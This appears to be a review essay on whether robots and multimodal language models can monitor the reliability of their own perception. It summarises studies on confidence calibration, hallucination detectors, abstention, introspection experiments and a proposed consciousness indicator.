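A robot that can move its camera needs a rule for when to stop looking. It can stop when the combined evidence from its views reaches a fixed threshold, without monitoring its own perception, provided that the probability from each view is calibrated and the errors in different views are independent.

Overconfidence does more damage when a robot combines several views than when it makes a single decision, because the error compounds. Suppose a robot must choose between two equally likely objects and gets an 80% probability for the same one from each of three views. Treated as independent, the views give combined odds of 4³, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. If each view is really right only 65% of the time, the correct figure is about 86%, and it is lower still if the same smear on the lens affects all three views. The robot could use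 an estimate of the camera's reliability under current conditions to decide to keep looking.

How far a machine can see also matters, as it does for animals, because monitoring takes time. *RoboMonitor* takes about 0.2 seconds to process each set of observations. A car at 15 m/s would travel 3 m in that time, which is acceptable if an obstacle is 100 m away but not if it is 5 m away.

Machines that work with people also need a common scale of confidence, since pairs who only share how sure they feel can do worse than their better member. Calibration provides one, because a person can learn what the machine's 80% means and compare it with their own judgement. It is less clear how well this works for multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in words. Even a calibrated number can mislead when conditions change, so it may help more if the machine also reports, for example,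 that its camera works badly at night.

### Can better training replace a monitor?

There is a good argument that separate monitors are a temporary measure and will be needed less as perception improves. Pretraining on more varied images improves a network's accuracy and calibration, and leaves fewer conditions unfamiliar to it. When a monitor reveals a classifier's weaknesses, developers can often turn those findings into training data for the classifier.

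One reason an artificial perceiver would need to monitor itself is that conditions keep changing after training ends. Rabanser and Papernot found that as they corrupted images more severely, classifiers fell further short of perfectly ordering their answers by how likely they were to be right, and became "over-confidently wrong". Declining the least certain cases then gave less protection when it was most needed. Increasing scale reduces this problem slowly. Li and colleagues found that even the largest network they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, represented some unfamiliar images in a way that was indistinguishable from familiar ones.

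Damaged sensors are even harder to handle through training. If a smear on the lens hides a distant pedestrian, the image may look just like one of an empty road. Any confidence the network computes from that image alone will be the same in both cases, however well it has been trained. To distinguish them, the machine needs other information, such as images from a second camera, a radar signal or images from a moment earlier.

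The perception network could also be trained to use all of this information, which would work for kinds of damage included in the training data. A separate monitor has the advantage when the damage is new and shows up only over many observations. Suppose a car's camera and radar normally disagree about 2% of objects, but have disagreed about 20 of the last 200. Each disagreement could be an ordinary error, but 20 are very unlikely to be chance when the expected number is 4. The disagreements don't show which sensor is at fault, but the car can slow down and check both against something whose position is known. Berke and colleagues suggest a similar use for MetaCOG, treating a sudden change in its uncertainty about a detector as a warning that conditions have changed.

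The monitor would still depend on assumptions, such as that the two sensors do not fail together. The monitor must also be able to change what the machine does. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), which proposes a pair of monitors for automated vehicles, notes that an earlier system for delivery robots could identify problems with individual sensors but could not reconfigure the robot when a problem was serious.

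## Can today's AI models report how reliable their perception is?

An image classifier can only output labels and probabilities, but a person can show a multimodal language model a photograph and ask how sure it is of its answer. These models take images, video or sound as well as text. They build each answer from tokens (words or parts of words) and calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can measure a model's confidence by prompting it for a figure, by using the probability it calculated for its answer, or by training a separate program to detect signs of error in the network's internal activity.

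Suppose a model looks at a blurred road sign, gives "14" a probability of 40%, answers "Exit 14", and then reports 90% confidence. The 40% is a first-order representation, and the model may never use it to assess its own perception. The 90% is supposed to be about the model's answer, so it is the closest equivalent to a person's confidence rating. But a model trained on human writing could produce "90%" just because people often claim to be that sure.

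### Stated confidence and output probability

*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with output probability in seven models that answered multiple-choice questions about images. The table shows results for two of the models on MMBench, a broad set of questions, and MMStar, a harder set. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so confidence assigned at random would score 0.5.

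| Model and test | Calibration error, output probability | Calibration error, stated | Discrimination, output probability | Discrimination, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 8 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 28 | 22 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 4 | 38 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMStar | 12 | 29 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o's stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than its output probabilities but much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Qwen's stated confidence was no better than guessing. However, the researchers recorded a confidence of 50% whenever a model didn't state one, which may explain some of Qwen's poor results.

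Poor images make the difference clearer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small models on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible labels, and degraded the photographs in six ways. One model, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated an average confidence of 87–90% in every condition. Under heavy glare it was right 87% of the time, and its output probability separated right answers from wrong ones better (0.91) than its stated confidence did (0.69). In very dark images its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its stated confidence fell by only 3 points and its output probability by 6, and neither separated right answers from wrong ones well. The other model, SmolVLM, rarely stated a usable confidence figure.

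These results come from small samples. Qwen2-VL made only one mistake on the clean photographs, so its discrimination score there depends on that one answer. The failure in the dark is more convincing because it involves many errors and both models showed it. It means output probability can fail as a warning when one would be most useful.

Training can reduce a model's calibration error without making its confidence depend on what it has just seen and reasoned. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) trained models to state their confidence in their vision and in their reasoning separately, because a model can answer a question about a diagram wrongly either by misreading the diagram or by reasoning badly from it. They estimated how reliable the vision was without human labels, using how certain the model was of its tokens and how much its output changed when they altered the image.

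Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested one of these trained models and the model it came from on mathematical problems with images. They replaced each model's written description of the image with a different one and checked whether its stated confidence changed. Confidence stayed almost the same in about 40% of comparisons for the original model and 82–90% for the trained model. Hiding all of the written description, reasoning and answer did not lower confidence.

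The models also wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", but their confidence did not consistently fall afterwards. A model could still be well calibrated if it had learned how often it is right on easy and hard questions, much as observer B could be by saying "69%" on every trial. The test is limited because the image stayed in view throughout, so confidence could have depended on the image even though it depended little on the model's description of it.

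### Objects that are not there

Multimodal models sometimes describe objects that an image doesn't contain, perhaps because those objects usually appear in such scenes. For example, a model may mention a kettle when shown a kitchen without one. This resembles a failure of reality monitoring, because the model treats something it generated from expectation as something in the image.

When a model names an object that isn't in an image, its internal activity often contains evidence of the mistake. *CLOSE* (2026) presents a program that reads this activity at the moment a model names an object. The program learned without human labels, from signs such as whether information from the image had reached the word and whether expectations from language had overridden it. It worked best on the middle layers of the network. The program ranked the objects that models said were present by the risk that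 they were absent. The riskiest 35% of mentions included 68–82% of the absent objects, but only 17–29% of those actually present.

Such detection is useful but far from perfect. If a model reports 1,000 objects as present and 100 of them are absent, a program with middling rates (catching 75% of absent objects and wrongly flagging 23% of real ones) would flag 75 absent objects and 207 real ones. Deleting every flagged object would cut the share of absent ones from 10% to 3.5%, but it would also remove those 207 real objects.

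*HALP* (2026) goes further and uses a model's internal states to predict the risk of such errors before the model produces any tokens. In both cases, though, researchers added the monitoring program. The model still names the absent kettle, so the evidence inside it has not prevented the mistake.

### Declining to answer

A model that can tell when its view is inadequate should decline to answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered science and engineering questions so that nobody could determine the answer, for example by masking the relevant part of a picture. One version of the prompt left the models free to decline, another also asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5, and another warned of consequences for wrong answers.

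| Model | Declined unanswerable questions when free to | When also asked for a score | When warned | Right on answerable questions when free to decline | When warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 27% | 42% | 61% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 5% | 39% | 37% | 68% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 4% | 8% | 18% | 50% | 47% |

The warning seems to have mainly changed the model's criterion for answering. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 42% of the unanswerable questions, it declined no more than about 5% of the answerable ones, so it could partly tell the two apart but normally answered anyway. In another test, a second copy of the model checked the first one's answers. Claude declined 83% of the unanswerable questions in this setup, even though it was given no warning, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 38%.

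According to Madhusudhan and colleagues, models were more likely to decline to answer when evidence was missing than when it was degraded or contradictory. Other models often failed to do so even when evidence was missing. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash what blacked-out videos showed, and the model chose the correct answer, "none of the above", only 3% of the time. When the researchers removed the sound and asked about the audio instead, the model was right 1% of the time.

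In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA answered yes-or-no questions about 300 images. It missed 8% of the objects in normal images, 22% when the images were half blacked out and 39% when they were three-quarters blacked out. It never answered "unknown", and with no image it answered "no" to every question. A person looking through a mostly covered window would know that not seeing a dog is weak evidence that no dog is there.

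Misleading evidence causes a different kind of error. In one example from the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), the image, sound and text were all corrupted, and none contained a cat. The text came from *Black Beauty*, a novel about a horse, but the model MiniCPM concluded that the subject was a cat because the story's account of growing up on a farm would fit a cat. GPT-4o-mini made the opposite error when it declined to identify a typewriter even though nothing was corrupted.

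### Confidence or a guess about difficulty?

A model that is less confident about blurred images may only be responding to the blur, just as an animal can slow down in fog without assessing its own eyes. Some questions are also hard for every model, so low confidence on them may reflect only their general difficulty. To show that a model monitors its own perception, researchers should test whether its confidence predicts its errors better than another model could from the same input.

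In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) applied a version of this test to 33 models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Before a model answered any test questions, they showed it two examples of a kind of task, such as counting objects or reading text, and asked what percentage it would get right. The open models in the analysis predicted 84% on average and scored 72%. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% and scored 87%, but its lowest prediction was for finding small details in large images, which was one of its best tasks.

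The researchers then checked which of two kinds of task each model expected to be harder. The open models' predictions were right for 52% of pairs, weighted by the size of the difference, while predictions based on the average accuracy of other models were right for 94%. Someone deciding which tasks not to give a model would therefore do much better by looking at how other models perform than by asking the model.

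To isolate what a model can tell about itself, Kim and Moon used a stricter measure:

1. They predicted the model's accuracy on each kind of task from the other models' average. The differences between predicted and actual accuracy show where the model is unusually strong or weak.
2. They did the same with the model's own forecasts, to find where it expected to do unusually well or badly.
3. They correlated the two sets of differences. A score of 0 means that the forecasts contain nothing specific to the model.

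The open models' forecasts scored 0.12, which was not reliably above zero. The confidence they stated right after each answer scored 0.13. But the probabilities the models gave to their own answers scored 0.26 with only five questions of each kind and 0.36 with all of them. Other models' probabilities scored about zero. GPT-6.1 Terra's output probabilities scored 0.49 with all the questions, and its forecasts scored −0.45.

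The models contain information about their own weaknesses that they don't express in words. But an output probability can reflect a weakness without the model monitoring its own perception. The study also compared kinds of task and didn't test whether confidence identifies individual mistakes.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained programs to predict whether a text model would answer each question correctly, using either the model's own internal activity or another model's. Across all questions, the two worked about equally well. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a program using the other model's activity could do well just by detecting whether that model would be right. On questions where only one model was right, a model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. They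 suggest that the factual advantage comes from retrieving memories specific to the model. Vision might offer a similar advantage, since models process images differently.

A program can read different information from a model than the model can report. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that text models' stated estimates of difficulty predicted another model's performance about as well as they predicted their own.

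Other studies have tested for privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model has but an outside observer lacks. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, and asked other models to judge it from the same text. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models judged themselves no better than other models did and seemed to rely on the style of the writing. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did when both had the same record of its past behaviour (correlations of 0.28 and 0.19). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no privileged access in two small models trained to predict their own behaviour.

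However, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that leading models do have privileged access to how they will behave. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped to predict the model's behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. But a model can predict its own choice by following the same steps it would use to choose, without representing anything about itself. This would not help it detect a perceptual mistake, because repeating the steps would usually repeat the mistake.

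### Detecting inserted states

Researchers can also insert a signal into a model and test whether the model reports it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey told models that he might insert "thoughts" into their internal activity. On some trials he added a pattern associated with a concept, and on others he added nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an inserted thought and correctly named the concept, such as capital letters, before the pattern had affected any text from which it could have inferred this. Other models did so less often.

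The grading rules in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) require a model to report the intrusion before or while naming the concept. Naming the concept alone is not enough to pass such a test, because an inserted pattern for "bread" could make a model write about bread without detecting anything unusual. A model that denies any intrusion and mentions its "usual thoughts" about bread fails.

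Success depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the earlier part of a conversation, then asked the model whether anything had happened. It reported the insertion 0.3% of the time. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it did so 39.9% of the time, and false reports rose by only 0.6%. It was also poor at identifying which of nine concepts had been inserted. Its answers conveyed about 1 bit of information, while perfect answers would convey 3.2 bits if the concepts were equally common. Signs of detection appeared inside the network even when the model denied any insertion, but they weakened in the final layers.

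These experiments show that some language models can detect some changes to their internal activity, but it is less clear what they detect. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites follow-up work by Lederman and Mahowald, who describe the ability as "content-agnostic", and by Fornasiere and colleagues, who report that models recognise random noise in their activity. Recognising noise is closer to what Lau's discriminator is supposed to do. But a perceptual version of the test would have to insert the pattern for a red dot into a multimodal model and see whether the model could tell the pattern from a dot in the image.

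### A possible indicator of consciousness

In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues proposed a list of indicators for assessing whether an AI system might be conscious, and they updated it in 2025. They took the indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and assumed, for the sake of the assessment, that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. One indicator, which comes from higher-order theories such as Lau's, is monitoring that separates reliable perceptual representations from noise. Meeting this indicator is meant to raise the probability that a system is conscious, without settling whether it is.

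Michel, adapting a thought experiment of Lau's, describes a simple robot that would have this kind of monitoring. It has colour sensors, a general system for forming beliefs, and a discriminator placed between the two. Noise sometimes activates the sensors. If the discriminator marks a "red" signal as reflecting the world, the robot is strongly disposed to believe that something red is there, even if it has other evidence that nothing red is there. It might report that it knows there is nothing red but still has the urge to believe otherwise.

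The robot also judges how similar colours are by how easily its sensors tell them apart. If its red and blue sensors respond almost identically, the two colours will seem the same to it, even after someone tells it they differ. Michel combines the discriminator with quality space theory, which holds that red looks more like pink than like green because red is harder to tell from pink than from green. On his view, the discriminator explains why the robot would be conscious of a colour at all, and the pattern of similarities explains what the colour would be like for it.

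Michel considers such a robot as good a guess as any at what a conscious artificial system would look like. Lau accepts that many people will doubt it has experiences, but asks whether alternatives such as a piece of brain tissue in a dish or a simple network that broadcasts information widely are more plausible. This comparison makes the robot a reasonable candidate only for someone who already thinks some fairly simple system could be conscious.

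Others, such as Herzog and Doerig, think that reality monitoring can happen without consciousness. No robot would persuade people who think that experience depends on living tissue. The robot's reports cannot settle the dispute, because a programmer could make a machine without a discriminator print the same sentence about an urge to believe in red. On Michel's theory, consciousness depends on the mechanism behind the report, but critics would deny that even the right mechanism is enough.

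Present evidence does not establish that multimodal models have the indicator. They contain signals that vary with their reliability, but in most of these studies a researcher or a separate program uses those signals to tell reliable perceptions from unreliable ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) comes closer. It concludes that internal confidence signals drive Gemma 3 27B's decision to abstain, although they only modestly separated its right answers from its wrong ones (about 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5). That is a form of control by confidence, but the questions involved no images, and the confidence may be about the answer options instead of the model's own states.

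Inaccurate confidence reports also don't show that models lack the indicator. People misjudge their own reliability too, and a multimodal model could have a discriminator that works badly in low light, or one whose output doesn't affect what the model says.

A better test would look for the mechanism itself. Michel cites experiments in which an image that moves with the eye, and so stays fixed on the retina, fades from view, presumably because objects in the world rarely follow our eye movements. Researchers could give a robot a similar signal, such as a mark that stays in the same place in every frame while the camera turns, and see whether the robot stops treating the mark as an object. A simple filter could produce the same result, so they would also need to find an internal state that labels the signal as unreliable. If changing that label made the robot treat the mark as an object again,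 with the signal itself unchanged, the robot would have something much closer to the proposed indicator than a probability attached to an answer.
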